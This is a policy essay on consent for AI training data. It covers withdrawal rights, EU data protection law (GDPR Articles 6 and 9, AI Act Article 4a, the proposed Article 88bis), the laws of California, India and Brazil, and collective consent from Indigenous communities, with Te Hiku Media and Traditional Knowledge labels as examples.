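> You can withdraw at any time. If you withdraw before 1 March, we will delete all your answers, and nobody will have trained on them or received a copy. If you withdraw later, we will delete our copy within 30 days, leave your answers out of future versions of the dataset, and tell everyone registered to use it to delete them. We can't recall copies we don't know about. We will not use your answers to train new models, and we will retrain our reward model without them before we use it again. Models we have already trained may still reflect your answers. We will stop offering those models by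 the end of next year, but we can't recall any that people have downloaded. Our models may still reflect views you hold if other people hold them too.

To keep this promise, the developer needs a code linking each person to her answers, a register of recipients and a retirement date for each model. The retirement date is especially valuable because the developer then stops using a model that her answers influenced, without any unlearning. The developer can still use suppression to stop a model from repeating something private she wrote, as long as it doesn't call this deletion.

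Critics can fairly object that a right with so many exceptions doesn't give participants control. A participant can't undo what the current model learned from her, can't check the developer's work and can't stop the model from making claims about people like her. Even a chance to withdraw before release may come too early. Cianfarani and Cohen describe Bob, who sees no sign of his personal information in a trial version of a model and leaves his data in. After other people delete their data, the final version reproduces his information, and by then the developer has published the model for anyone to download.

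They also show that people who coordinate their requests can affect a model more than people who act separately. They give the example of a writers' guild whose members vote to withdraw their novels together, and relate this to "data strikes", in which users withhold data to pressure a company. A group could therefore have bargaining power that a single participant lacks, though it would need a way to decide for its members.

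For an individual contributor, the objection seems right about models that already exist. The promise of withdrawal lets her stop future use of her data, which is useful because developers often replace their models, but calling it control over her data would mislead her. She has full control only until training starts, so there should be a waiting period, which CuRe's consent form lacked, before training as well as before publication.

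## What does the law require?

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people who have consented to the use of their personal data can withdraw that consent, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 to organisations based in the EU and to foreign ones that offer products to people there or monitor them. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, so a developer isn't at fault merely because it trained a model before someone withdrew. But the developer must erase the data it holds about that person unless it has another legal ground for keeping it. Whether this duty extends to the model depends on whether the model contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which includes the national regulators, concluded in 2024 that regulators must decide this case by case.

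### What counts as consent

Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent is freely given only if a person can refuse without being worse off for it. A chatbot that wouldn't work until a user stated her religion would fail this test, because it can answer most questions without that information. Regulators are also wary of consent between workers and employers, since most people are reluctant to refuse their employer. A data-labelling vendor that asks its workers about their ethnicity should therefore make the question optional.

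Consent is specific when people can agree to one purpose, such as personalisation, and refuse another, such as training. It is informed only if they know at least who is collecting the data, what for, and that they can withdraw. Unambiguous consent requires an action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. An opt-out setting of the kind King and colleagues described therefore can't provide consent under the GDPR. A developer that trains on Europeans' chats by default needs a different legal ground, usually legitimate interest.

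### Why religion and ethnicity need an extra ground

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, any use of personal data needs one of six legal grounds, which include consent and legitimate interest. Article 9 also bans the use of special category data, with a short list of exceptions. This category includes data about racial or ethnic origin, religious and philosophical beliefs, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. A developer who uses such data has to satisfy both articles.

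Much cultural data falls outside Article 9's list. Nationality, first language, age and gender are ordinary personal data. CuRe's consent form collected several of these facts and nothing on the list, although birthplace, nationality and first language may together reveal a person's ethnic origin.

Guesses about a person can also count as special category data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this category includes data from which someone can indirectly deduce a person's sexual orientation. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban on processing such data applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. An assistant that wrongly records a user as Hindu because of their surname is therefore probably processing special category data. It is unclear how far this reasoning extends, since almost any name or postcode hints at someone's origins. If a name has only made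 some words in a reply more probable, and no guess was recorded, it is hard to say what sensitive data the developer has used.

| Ground | What it takes | Does it lift the ban on sensitive data? |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit consent | An express statement, such as a box ticked beside a sentence that names the data and the purpose | Yes |
| Substantial public interest | An EU or national law that permits the use and sets safeguards | Yes, within that law's terms |
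| Research | An EU or national law, plus safeguards such as pseudonymisation | Yes, within that law's terms |
| Legitimate interest | A genuine interest, a need for the data, and a fair balance against the person's rights | No |

These grounds differ mainly in who decides whether the data can be used. With explicit consent the person decides, and with substantial public interest the legislature does. Under legitimate interest the company decides first. The person can then object for reasons related to her own situation, and the company has to stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue.

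Research rules vary by country. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on sensitive data without consent if the researchers' interests substantially outweigh the person's. But it generally requires consent to publish personal data.

Research participants can easily misunderstand the legal effect of signing a consent form. A university may ask for their consent for ethical reasons while relying on research law as its legal ground for using their data. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of amendments to the GDPR, distinguishes consent to take part in research from consent under the GDPR. A participant who withdraws from a study may therefore have weaker rights over her earlier answers than she expected from the form, so a good form would state the legal ground.

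### Using sensitive data to correct bias

A developer needs data on ethnicity to check whether its model treats ethnic groups unequally, and the EU's AI Act now lets it use such data without consent. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made this change by adding Article 4a to the act. The regulation justifies the article on the grounds that detecting and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination.

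An earlier version of this permission covered only the providers of high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026, also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models (text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This extension matters a great deal for value alignment because most chatbots aren't high-risk.

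For the newly covered organisations, the bias must be likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Using the data must also be "strictly necessary", a standard that, according to SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI*, the Council restored during the negotiations. Article 4a doesn't oblige these organisations to look for bias. If they use sensitive data to do so, they have to meet six conditions:

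| | Condition | What it means for a chatbot developer |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job | Consider invented users and anonymous records first |
| (b) | Technical limits on re-use, with state-of-the-art security and privacy protection | Don't let the same records feed advertising or personalisation |
| (c) | Strict, documented access for authorised people who must keep the data confidential | Keep a log of which employees opened the records |
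| (d) | No other party receives the data or has access to them | Don't share or publish the records |
| (e) | Deletion once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | Don't keep a permanent file of people's religions |
| (f) | Records of why sensitive data were strictly necessary and other data wouldn't do | Explain in writing what the alternatives would have missed |

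Article 4a does not require consent for collection. The rest of the GDPR still applies, so the developer also needs a legal ground under Article 6, probably legitimate interest, and normally has to tell people about the use. People may also have a limited right to object.

There is a good reason not to require consent. If people who fear discrimination are the most likely to refuse, a check that includes only volunteers may miss the people it is meant to protect. But the conditions also don't require a developer to get its labels from the people themselves. It could infer users' ethnicity from their names without asking them, test the model and delete the labels. The limits on access and storage would address the argument from misuse reasonably well, but this approach would hardly address the argument that people should identify themselves.

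### Three uses of cultural data

Article 4a doesn't mention value alignment, so how it applies to cultural data is a matter of interpretation. The analysis of the three cases below relies on the article's wording rather than on a ruling by a court or regulator.

Legislators wrote the article so that developers could check models for ethnic bias. A developer that suspects its chatbot of recommending lower salaries to Black users can probably use ethnic data without consent, because it is looking for possible discrimination. It would have a weaker case if it wanted to know whether Black users liked the chatbot's recipes less than other users did.

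Strict necessity may also limit how many people the developer can include. If about 380 paid participants who have given explicit consent are enough to estimate how often the model satisfies a group's members, labelling the ethnicity of every account holder is hard to justify. Article 4a would be more useful where volunteers are scarce or unlikely to be typical of the group.

Two conditions could make checks less reliable. Condition (d) may stop the developer from giving the records to an independent auditor. It isn't clear whether "other parties" includes a contractor working on the developer's instructions, but an independent auditor looks more like another party. Condition (e) requires the developer to delete the records once it has corrected the bias, so it may have to collect new data to check its next model for the same fault. Auditors can partly avoid both problems by using invented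 accounts that differ only in name or dialect, since these contain no real person's data.

**Training a model to suit a culture.** Suppose a chatbot gives unsafe advice to diabetic users who are fasting for Ramadan, and the developer retrains it on examples from Muslim patients. Article 4a may well allow this because the bias affects people's health. If the developer only wants the chatbot's wedding suggestions to appeal more to Muslim users, it will struggle to show that the current suggestions harm anyone's rights. Most cultural alignment falls between these two examples.

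Sorensen and colleagues found that value profiles can predict people's judgments better than demographic labels do, so a developer may also struggle to show that it strictly needs data on religion or ethnicity. However, a value profile that records political or religious beliefs is itself special category data, so replacing the labels with profiles doesn't always avoid collecting such data.

Article 4a is also a poor basis for personalisation, because it requires the data to be deleted once the bias is corrected, whereas an assistant that remembers a user's religion is meant to keep the record. Explicit consent is the safer basis for remembering a user's religion and for most cultural training that uses sensitive labels.

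Condition (d) appears to rule out publishing an open preference dataset that lists people's choices alongside their religion or ethnicity, because anyone could download the sensitive data. The condition has no exception for researchers who sign a contract, so it seems to rule out restricted access too. A university that only collects and publishes data may not qualify for Article 4a at all, because it neither provides nor uses an AI system.

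Publication would therefore normally need explicit consent, or data so thoroughly anonymised that the GDPR no longer applies. Even explicit consent doesn't cover all the reuse that an open licence permits. Anyone who downloads personal data for their own purposes generally becomes responsible for that data under the GDPR and needs their own legal ground for using it. Under the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on consent, the consent form should name any other organisations that want to rely on the original consent. The publisher of an open dataset can't name them, because it doesn't know who will download the data.

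Projects modelled on PRISM face a serious difficulty. Participants can agree to publication, but a company that later trains a commercial model on their ethnicity and choices can't simply treat that agreement as consent to its own use. Restricting access solves more of the problem, since the research team can name approved organisations and ask participants for consent again when a new one applies. Leaving the sensitive columns out of the public file also helps.

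### Should AI training rest on legitimate interest?

The EU is also debating a broader change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed several amendments to the GDPR. One would confirm that legitimate interest can be a legal basis for developing and operating AI, as ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* explains. Companies often rely on this basis already, but its validity for AI training is disputed.

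The member states' governments, who negotiate as the Council of the EU, at first opposed the change. In April 2026, Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that opposition as final. By June, however, a draft had reopened the possibility in its recitals, explanatory passages that guide how a law is interpreted but are not binding. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that little of the proposed reforms remained outside recitals and regulators' guidance.

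On 21 October 2026 the Council announced its negotiating position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The full text, document ST 14756/26, followed a day later and puts the rule back into the body of the GDPR as Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) summarises its terms:

- A developer may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent.
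- The balancing test still applies, so the person's interests can outweigh the developer's.
- Safeguards and the GDPR's existing right to object apply to all processing for AI, whatever its legal ground.
- Sensitive data may be present in training data only incidentally. A developer that finds them must delete them or, if that is technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

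None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the two institutions can start negotiating. In March, the heads of government asked for an agreement by the end of 2026, which is no longer possible.

Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about the basic aim of the Digital Omnibus. The Social Democrat Marina Kaljurand rejects any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants real deregulation, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026). Other members have submitted more than 1,500 amendments to the negotiators' draft. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) describes the draft as largely preserving safeguards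 for people's rights over their data.

### What the change would mean for cultural data

The exception in Article 88bis covers sensitive data that end up in a training set by accident. It would not let a developer compile a dataset of people's religions without their consent, because the June draft states that the exception doesn't apply where the data are necessary for the purpose. The developer would still have to rely on explicit consent, Article 4a or another existing exception.

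The June draft also excludes sensitive data that people give an AI system while using it. If the final law keeps this exclusion, a developer couldn't rely on the exception to train on a user's remark that she is fasting for Ramadan. Even replying to her may require explicit consent, because Article 9 has no exception for providing a requested service. A developer could explain at sign-up that chats may include sensitive information and ask for explicit consent to use it in replies, separately from any consent to training.

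The change would most affect cultural data that are not on the sensitive list, such as data about dialect, customs, food and family life. Developers could train on these data with more legal certainty, and people who disliked this would have to object. Opt-out would therefore become the normal rule for much of the cultural data in chats and posts.

The draft gives filtering at the collection stage as an example of a suitable precaution under the rule on incidental data. A developer that removed every post in which an identifiable person mentions their faith would protect the person's privacy, but its model would learn less from devout people than from others. Models already lean towards secular, self-expression values, so careless filtering could increase a bias that cultural alignment is supposed to reduce. Developers could offset this by also collecting data from religious participants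 who give explicit consent.

The Council also wants to clarify when pseudonymised data count as personal. KIberblick reports that they would not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people they describe. This could make it easier to share pseudonymised records with an approved laboratory. It would help less with open datasets, because the recipients would include colleagues and relatives who might recognise a participant from a few facts.

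### The arguments over Article 88bis

Supporters mainly cite certainty and competition. The Irish minister Thomas Byrne expects the Council's wider package to cut compliance costs and promote innovation (White, 2026, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Salla believes that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. According to the June draft, some uses also benefit the people the data describes, such as when a developer needs personal data to detect bias or make a service more accessible. For cultural alignment, another argument is that a model trained only on data from people who opt in may represent everyone else badly.

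The data protection authorities were lukewarm about the new rule in their joint opinion of February 2026. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, a set of slides on the negotiations, they saw no need for the rule, but if legislators kept it, they wanted greater transparency and clarity about the balancing test and the right to object. Agence Europe describes the same opinion as support conditional on safeguards, which makes them sound keener. Their doubt is understandable, since the European Data Protection Board had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify AI training.

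The Austrian privacy group noyb is much more hostile. Its statement on the Council's vote, *AI* (2026), calls the change "digital expropriation". The group objects that companies could use data that people entered decades ago, and data about people who were never their customers. It also argues that the safeguards in the text add nothing, because they would apply anyway, and that the change would mainly benefit large American companies that already hold enormous amounts of data.

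noyb goes too far when it claims that AI processing would automatically be lawful, given that the balancing test remains. But its objection to the safeguards is a good one. Someone who objects under the existing rule has to give reasons related to her own situation. The June draft had listed an unconditional right to object among the safeguards that should count in a developer's favour, and making that right compulsory would give people much better control.

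*The Digital Omnibus*, from the digital rights network EDRi, warns that a special rule for AI risks creating a presumption that large-scale reuse is acceptable. The balancing test would still formally apply, but companies and courts might start by assuming that the developer's interests prevail. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia raised a related objection, that the GDPR shouldn't single out one technology.

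Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Germany had been pressing for looser rules, so the vote was not simply a contest between privacy and business. Germany wanted to exempt some companies from the GDPR altogether, and it criticised the Council's text for protecting trade secrets too weakly. Not everyone who works with these rules welcomes the change. *Compliance experts warn EU AI proposal could weaken data privacy* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 64% of 114 senior compliance professionals in Irish financial services opposed AI development without prior consent. The sample is small and comes from one industry, though its members might have been expected to welcome less paperwork.

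### California, India and Brazil

A single project, such as Meta's Community Alignment, can involve people protected by several privacy laws. These laws differ most on whether data about religion and ethnicity gets special protection and whether a company can use it without asking permission.

| | Does the law single out religion and ethnicity? | Does it cover guesses about a person? | Can a company act without consent? |
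|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Yes, even wrong ones | Only under an exception such as Article 4a |
| California | Yes | Yes, when they form part of a profile | Usually, though the person can limit some uses |
| India | No | Probably, under its general definition of personal data | Only for uses the law lists or exempts |
| Brazil | Yes | Yes, if they reveal sensitive data and could cause harm | Only for reasons the law lists, which exclude legitimate interest |

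The California Consumer Privacy Act takes an opt-out approach. Its list of sensitive information includes racial or ethnic origin and religious beliefs, but not political opinions. A company may generally collect sensitive information after giving notice, and a consumer can then tell the company to use it only for certain purposes, such as providing the service she asked for. This right doesn't apply when the company doesn't intend to infer characteristics about her. It may therefore not cover a chatbot that uses a remark about Ramadan only to suggest dinner, but it would cover one that uses the remark to infer her political views.

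The California Consumer Privacy Act deals with inferences more explicitly than the GDPR. Its definition of personal information includes inferences that a company draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, attitudes or behaviour. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who request their data are entitled to see these inferences, even those the company generated itself. A 2024 amendment added that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which strengthens the case for applying deletion rights to models. But the act covers only businesses, mostly large ones, so it does not normally apply to a university that publishes a preference dataset.

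India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 has no special category for sensitive data, so a person's religion gets the same protection as her email address. That protection is fairly strict because the act has no general ground of legitimate interest. Consent must be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and it covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. A recipe app that needs to know what a user eats couldn't rely on her consent to also collect her caste.

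The Indian act leaves two large gaps for AI training. It doesn't apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, so a developer can collect someone's public posts about religion or family without asking. It also exempts research and statistics that meet government standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about particular individuals. Training a general model might qualify for this exemption, but personalisation almost certainly wouldn't. Most of the duties on organisations begin in May 2027, 18 months after the government issued the rules.

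Brazil's General Data Protection Law is closer to the GDPR and in some respects stricter. A company that wants to use sensitive data needs specific consent, set apart from other terms, or one of a short list of reasons such as a legal obligation or the prevention of fraud. Legitimate interest, which can justify the use of ordinary data, is not on that list. The same rules apply to any processing that reveals sensitive data and could harm the person, so a stored guess about someone's religion is probably covered. An exception lets research institutions study sensitive data without consent, but it covers only public or non-profit bodies based in Brazil, so commercial developers can't use it.

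The simplest course for a project that spans these places is to ask every participant for explicit consent to each sensitive question and each purpose, even where the law would accept less. A company that applied each country's minimum would give French participants, but not Californians, a choice about data on their religion. Either approach asks only individuals for consent. All four laws give rights to identifiable people, so none of them allows a community, such as an Indigenous people, to refuse the use of a story that one of its members has agreed to share.

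## Who can consent on behalf of a community?

Many people share a ceremonial song, a small language or a rule about who may speak at a funeral, and a single recording can disclose it for all of them. Many Indigenous peoples and their supporters therefore want developers to obtain collective consent, which is a community's permission, given through its own procedures, to use data about it.

### Why individual consents don't add up

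Suppose a developer wants a story that a community of 500 people doesn't tell outsiders. It asks the members one by one, and each has a 1% chance of agreeing. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

The developer needs only one recording, so it will almost certainly get the story even though about 495 of the 500 members would refuse. Requiring everyone's agreement would instead let any one member block the recording. If each member were 99% likely to agree, the chance of all 500 agreeing would be 0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%. Most communities would want something in between, such as a decision by elders, a council or a vote, and individual consent forms can't provide that.

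Research using individuals' data can also harm their community. *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* (Anderson, Hudson and colleagues, 2026) cites the Havasupai Tribe of Arizona, which sued Arizona State University after researchers reused data about its members without consent. Members had given blood for diabetes research, but researchers also used it to study the tribe's ancient migrations, and that study challenged the tribe's own account of its origins. Even if a member had agreed to the migration study, they could not have consented for the rest of the tribe, whose history it also concerned.

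Copyright rarely helps a community control recordings of its members, because it usually belongs to whoever made the recording and not to the people recorded. The main international support for collective consent is the 2007 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Article 31 recognises Indigenous peoples' right to control their cultural heritage, including oral traditions, literatures and performing arts, but the declaration isn't a binding treaty.

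Miole and Park (2026), in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle*, want AI policy to follow the declaration's standard of free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people agrees without pressure, before the work starts and with knowledge of what it involves. They would apply this standard to the design, deployment, evaluation and revision of an AI system, and they argue that some knowledge should never be digitised. Seeking consent for each revision would be very hard when developers release several models a year. A community could instead consent to a purpose, and the developer could ask again only when the purpose changed.

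### From principles to contracts

The best-known statement of what developers owe Indigenous peoples is the CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance, which grew out of a 2018 workshop in Botswana. Carroll, Garba and colleagues (2020), in *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, present them as a complement to the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is about making data easy to use, while CARE is about who benefits and who decides. For a developer that wants to train a model on a people's recorded proverbs, the four principles would mean roughly this:

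- **Collective benefit:** the people get something they can use, such as a teaching tool in their own language.
- **Authority to control:** they set the rules for who may hold and use the recordings.
- **Responsibility:** the developer builds a lasting relationship with them and helps them to develop their own skills with data.
- **Ethics:** they judge the possible harms and benefits by their own values.

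The principles don't specify whom a developer should ask or what to do if a people is divided. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that putting the principles into practice needs further work on tools and policies. Licences, labels and data platforms are attempts to provide such tools and policies.

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster that belongs to five Māori tribes in the far north of New Zealand, wrote its own licence, the *Kaitiakitanga License*, named after the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings it holds according to Māori custom but does not claim to own them, and any benefit from them must return to the people they came from. Under the licence, people who share recordings through Te Hiku's app agree that it may use them to improve its speech models, but only for purposes consistent with Māori values and the revival of the Māori language. Te Hiku also forbids people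 to use its transcription tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without this ban, a company could transcribe thousands of hours of Māori broadcasts with the tool and train a rival model on the results.

Communities that don't hold the copyright in their own heritage can use Traditional Knowledge labels. The non-profit Local Contexts runs the system, which has 30 labels (including some for biological data) in three groups. Provenance labels name the community that material came from, protocol labels explain its customs for sharing the material, and permission labels state which uses it accepts. The icons are the same everywhere, but each community can rewrite the text beneath them. Museums and researchers can't apply the labels, so they use separate notices to signal that a community may have an interest in the material.

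Anderson and colleagues describe how the Passamaquoddy people of Maine decided which recordings of their songs and stories to share. The anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes made the recordings on wax cylinders in 1890. The catalogue later carried his name and listed Harvard University as the rights holder. By the time the Library of Congress restored the sound, the copyright had expired and anyone could legally use the recordings. The library gave the tribe digital copies and asked for nothing in return. Elders identified what was on them and agreed to share more than 70% of the recordings and their meanings for education, on condition that the record included Passamaquoddy names and nobody used the recordings commercially. A community can therefore give different answers for different songs, which a single signature on an archive licence would not allow.

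A community can use labels to state its terms, but a platform can require users to accept terms before they get the data. Mozilla Data Collective, which the non-profit Mozilla Foundation runs, hosts more than 470 datasets. Uploaders keep ownership, can choose or write a licence, and can admit only certain users or ask for payment. They may govern a dataset as individuals, co-operatives or trusts. The platform checks who its users are and binds them by contract.

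This makes community control possible but doesn't guarantee it, because an individual can upload data in a language that thousands of people speak. Mozilla's older project, Common Voice, which collects recordings from volunteers, is less restrictive. According to Mozilla Foundation's *community playbook*, anyone can mobilise speakers of a language without permission, the data carry open licences and the foundation has the final say over the project. A few enthusiasts could therefore release speech data without consulting anyone else who speaks the language. Since October 2025, Mozilla Foundation has distributed Common Voice only through Mozilla Data Collective, so developers must have an account and accept its terms. This makes it easier to trace who uses the data, but it doesn't give speakers a collective right to refuse.

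### From a recording to a speech model

Te Hiku's speech recognition model is a good test of collective consent because the broadcaster controlled the whole process. The table follows *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), Te Hiku's own account. The account describes who ran each step but doesn't set out formal vetoes, so the last column is partly inference.

| Step | What happened | Who could refuse |
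|---|---|---|
| Recording | From the 1990s, the station interviewed elders and recorded community meetings | The speaker or the hosts of the meeting |
| Mandate | In May 2013, elders and other native speakers passed two resolutions that set the station on a digital path | The people at the meeting |
| Archive | The station digitised thousands of hours of audio and began transcribing interviews | Te Hiku, on behalf of the five tribes |
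| New recordings | Speakers contributed their voices through an app | Each contributor |
| Model | Te Hiku used speech data to build a transcription tool and a synthetic Māori voice | Te Hiku |
| Outside use | Te Hiku decides on requests for the data or tools according to Māori custom | Te Hiku |

IC Magazine's *Indigenous Futures in Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model Te Hiku released in 2021, which combined archive recordings with new contributions, was 92% accurate, better than large technology companies' tools at the time. Community control therefore did not prevent a good result. However, Te Hiku had two things that many communities lack: public funding and, according to The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak*, help from a local technology company, Dragonfly Data Science.

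Consent is weakest for the oldest recordings. An elder who gave a radio interview in the 1990s could refuse the interview, but nobody asked whether a computer could learn from her voice, and she may have died before anyone could. Te Hiku considers the people on a recording, their ancestry and their relationships, but its account doesn't explain how a family could keep a relative's voice out of the training data. The elders' meeting gave the station a general mandate that a company licensing an archive would lack. Contacting families before training would be better still, because removing a voice from a finished model is so difficult.

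Permission to train a speech model also shouldn't cover value alignment. A speech recogniser mainly learns which sounds correspond to which words. A chatbot trained on the same transcripts would also learn what the elders said about marriage, land and religion, and could repeat it to strangers as Māori opinion. An elder who agrees to the speech recogniser might refuse the chatbot.

### Commons, companies and a Māori critic

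The United Nations has also shown interest in giving communities this kind of control. On 21 October 2026, UNESCO published the conclusions of a meeting it had convened in New York on 22 September with Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre that studies how institutions use data. According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions centre on data commons, which are shared arrangements in which communities set the conditions for accessing, using and managing their linguistic and cultural data. Indigenous peoples would make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design, rather than only supplying data in under-represented languages.

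The conclusions are not binding. They will be followed by a six-month programme of online training and mentoring for five or six Indigenous-led initiatives, very few compared with the more than 5,000 Indigenous cultures that Carroll and colleagues mention. UNESCO itself stresses that such initiatives need lasting support. AIthropology Lab adds that communities, governments and companies still have very unequal money and bargaining power, and that Microsoft helped convene the discussion. A commons needs users who will accept its terms, so Microsoft's involvement doesn't discredit the idea. But the proposal would be more convincing if companies had promised to leave data alone when a community refuses consent.

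Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, criticised AI firms in November 2026, comparing the collection of Māori data with the surveying and taking of Māori land (Hill, 2026, *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge*). She warned that companies that "don't care about us" will take the data, make money from it and sell Māori knowledge back to Māori people. Her community at Papawai Marae is considering how to recover data about its land and water and store it there.

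The comparison with land is imperfect, because people who lose land can no longer use it, whereas they keep a story after somebody copies it. They lose control over the story's meaning and the income from it. Craig's argument is therefore strongest where a company charges for a product built on a community's knowledge. Te Hiku's rule that benefits must return to the source addresses this argument directly.

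Large funders want something more open. The Gates Foundation's joint commitment, *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, calls for language data to be collected with consent, and then for data that nobody owns to be made commercially available to every builder. ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026) lists Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation among the organisations involved. The commitment also promises local ownership and value for the communities that take part. But once data are open to every builder, a community can't refuse a particular one, so it has to make its whole decision before release.

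### Who speaks for a scattered people or a large nation?

Te Hiku's mandate came from a meeting in the far north, yet 84% of the five tribes' members live elsewhere. They can use its archive, but online access doesn't give them a vote. The problem is manageable because the tribes have members and institutions that act for them. Te Hiku could announce a major new use, such as training a chatbot, and let members anywhere object.

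Most diasporas have no body that can consent for all their members. Millions of Brazilians have Lebanese ancestors, for example, but no council can speak for all of them. A church or cultural club can consent to the use of its own archive, but it speaks only for its members. A developer that treated such a club as the voice of all Lebanese Brazilians would be choosing the community's representatives for it.

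Deciding who can consent for a nation is even harder. Vietnam has about 100 million people and 54 officially recognised ethnic groups. Its government could license a state film archive, but if it consented to the use of "Vietnamese values", it would also be speaking for its critics, minorities and emigrants. A random panel of 1,000 citizens would be fairer and could tell a developer what people think of a plan, but it would have no authority to permit or refuse the use of a national culture.

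States have more bargaining power than villages. Noh (2026), in *The Data We Don't See*, recommends South Korea's approach to governing cultural data as a model for countries that want a say in how AI companies use their culture. This is a reasonable argument for public archives and collective bargaining over payment, but it doesn't show that a government may consent on its citizens' behalf to the use of their beliefs.

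Carroll and colleagues limit the problem by distinguishing Indigenous peoples, who have their own sovereignty, from other groups to which Indigenous people belong. They suggest that minority groups and other collectives could also use the principles, but those groups may have no recognised way to decide.

State recognition is a poor test of who counts as a people, because a government can refuse to recognise a group whose land or heritage it wants. Local Contexts therefore doesn't rely on governments to verify a community, which lets unrecognised peoples use its labels. A developer may then find that two bodies claim to represent the same people, and it should leave the shared material alone until they resolve the dispute. Choosing the body more willing to agree would defeat the purpose of asking for consent.

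### Members who disagree with their leaders

Only authorised representatives can apply a community's labels. Local Contexts explains that some communities set up a committee for this and others send proposals to a tribal council. It adds that an Indigenous researcher who wants labels on her research must work through her community. A council may therefore forbid a community member from sharing her own grandmother's songs.

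Even experts from the same community can disagree about the right terms for using its data. The Māori writer Karaitiana Taiuru argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have typically ignored traditional Māori models of property in favour of European ones. He proposes five new licences based on Te Hiku's. A developer that adopted one Māori licence and treated the matter as settled would be taking sides in this debate.

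The best way to handle dissent is to require both collective and individual consent. If the council agrees to share a story but the speaker refuses, her recording is left out. If she agrees but the council refuses, the story is left out, though she can still describe her own life and opinions. This prevents leaders from volunteering a speaker against her will and prevents her from exposing other members of the community.

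A council's refusal still restricts a member's freedom, and the line between her life and the community's stories won't always be clear. A woman's account of her wedding may include a ceremony that others consider private. Refusal can also endanger the culture it is meant to protect. *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* notes that people who fear exploitation sometimes withhold knowledge even from members of their own community, which stops it from passing to the next generation. A council's refusal should therefore apply only to outsiders' use, leave members free to learn, and be open to review. Local Contexts, for example, lets communities revise their labels, and the new text appears automatically on any website with a live connection to its system.

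### Leaders who would leave people out

Suppose 350 of the 500 adults in a community think only sons should inherit land. The council agrees to help with an alignment dataset and chooses 50 participants, all of whom share the majority's view. A model trained on the dataset learns that everyone in the community holds a belief that 30% reject. All 50 participants consented, but the dataset doesn't reflect the spread of views in the community, which cultural alignment is supposed to match.

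The CARE Principles offer little help here. They ask that Indigenous peoples assess harms by community values, and Carroll and colleagues leave each people to decide its own form of government and membership rules. This is understandable because outsiders have so often imposed both, but it does not protect a daughter who wants to inherit when her community's values are against it.

Leaders have a much stronger claim over a ceremony than over what members think about inheritance. A developer should therefore ask individuals for their opinions and seek collective consent only for shared material. One objection to this approach is that a foreign company would be bypassing a people's government to question its members, much as earlier researchers did. The developer can meet part of this objection by telling the leaders about the project and letting them comment on the questions and point out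 restricted knowledge. The leaders shouldn't choose the participants or see individual answers, because in a community of 500 a few facts would be enough to identify a dissenter.

If the leaders refuse these terms, the developer can leave the project instead of defying them, and stop claiming that its model represents the community.

### What if a developer ignores the label?

Local Contexts calls its labels "extra-legal", meaning that they work outside existing legislation. A label can therefore conflict with a legally binding licence. Anderson and colleagues give the example of a recording with a Creative Commons licence that allows any use with attribution and a label that reserves it for community use. They consider labels and Creative Commons licences compatible and recommend dialogue to settle such conflicts. That may work for a museum, but a company that has already downloaded the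 file has little reason to enter a dialogue because it already has a copyright licence.

Many developers never see the terms. Noh cites an audit of more than 1,800 AI training datasets in which over half of the licences were in the wrong category and more than 70% of the datasets lacked important information about attribution. If legal licences get lost this often as people copy data, voluntary labels will probably get lost at least as often.

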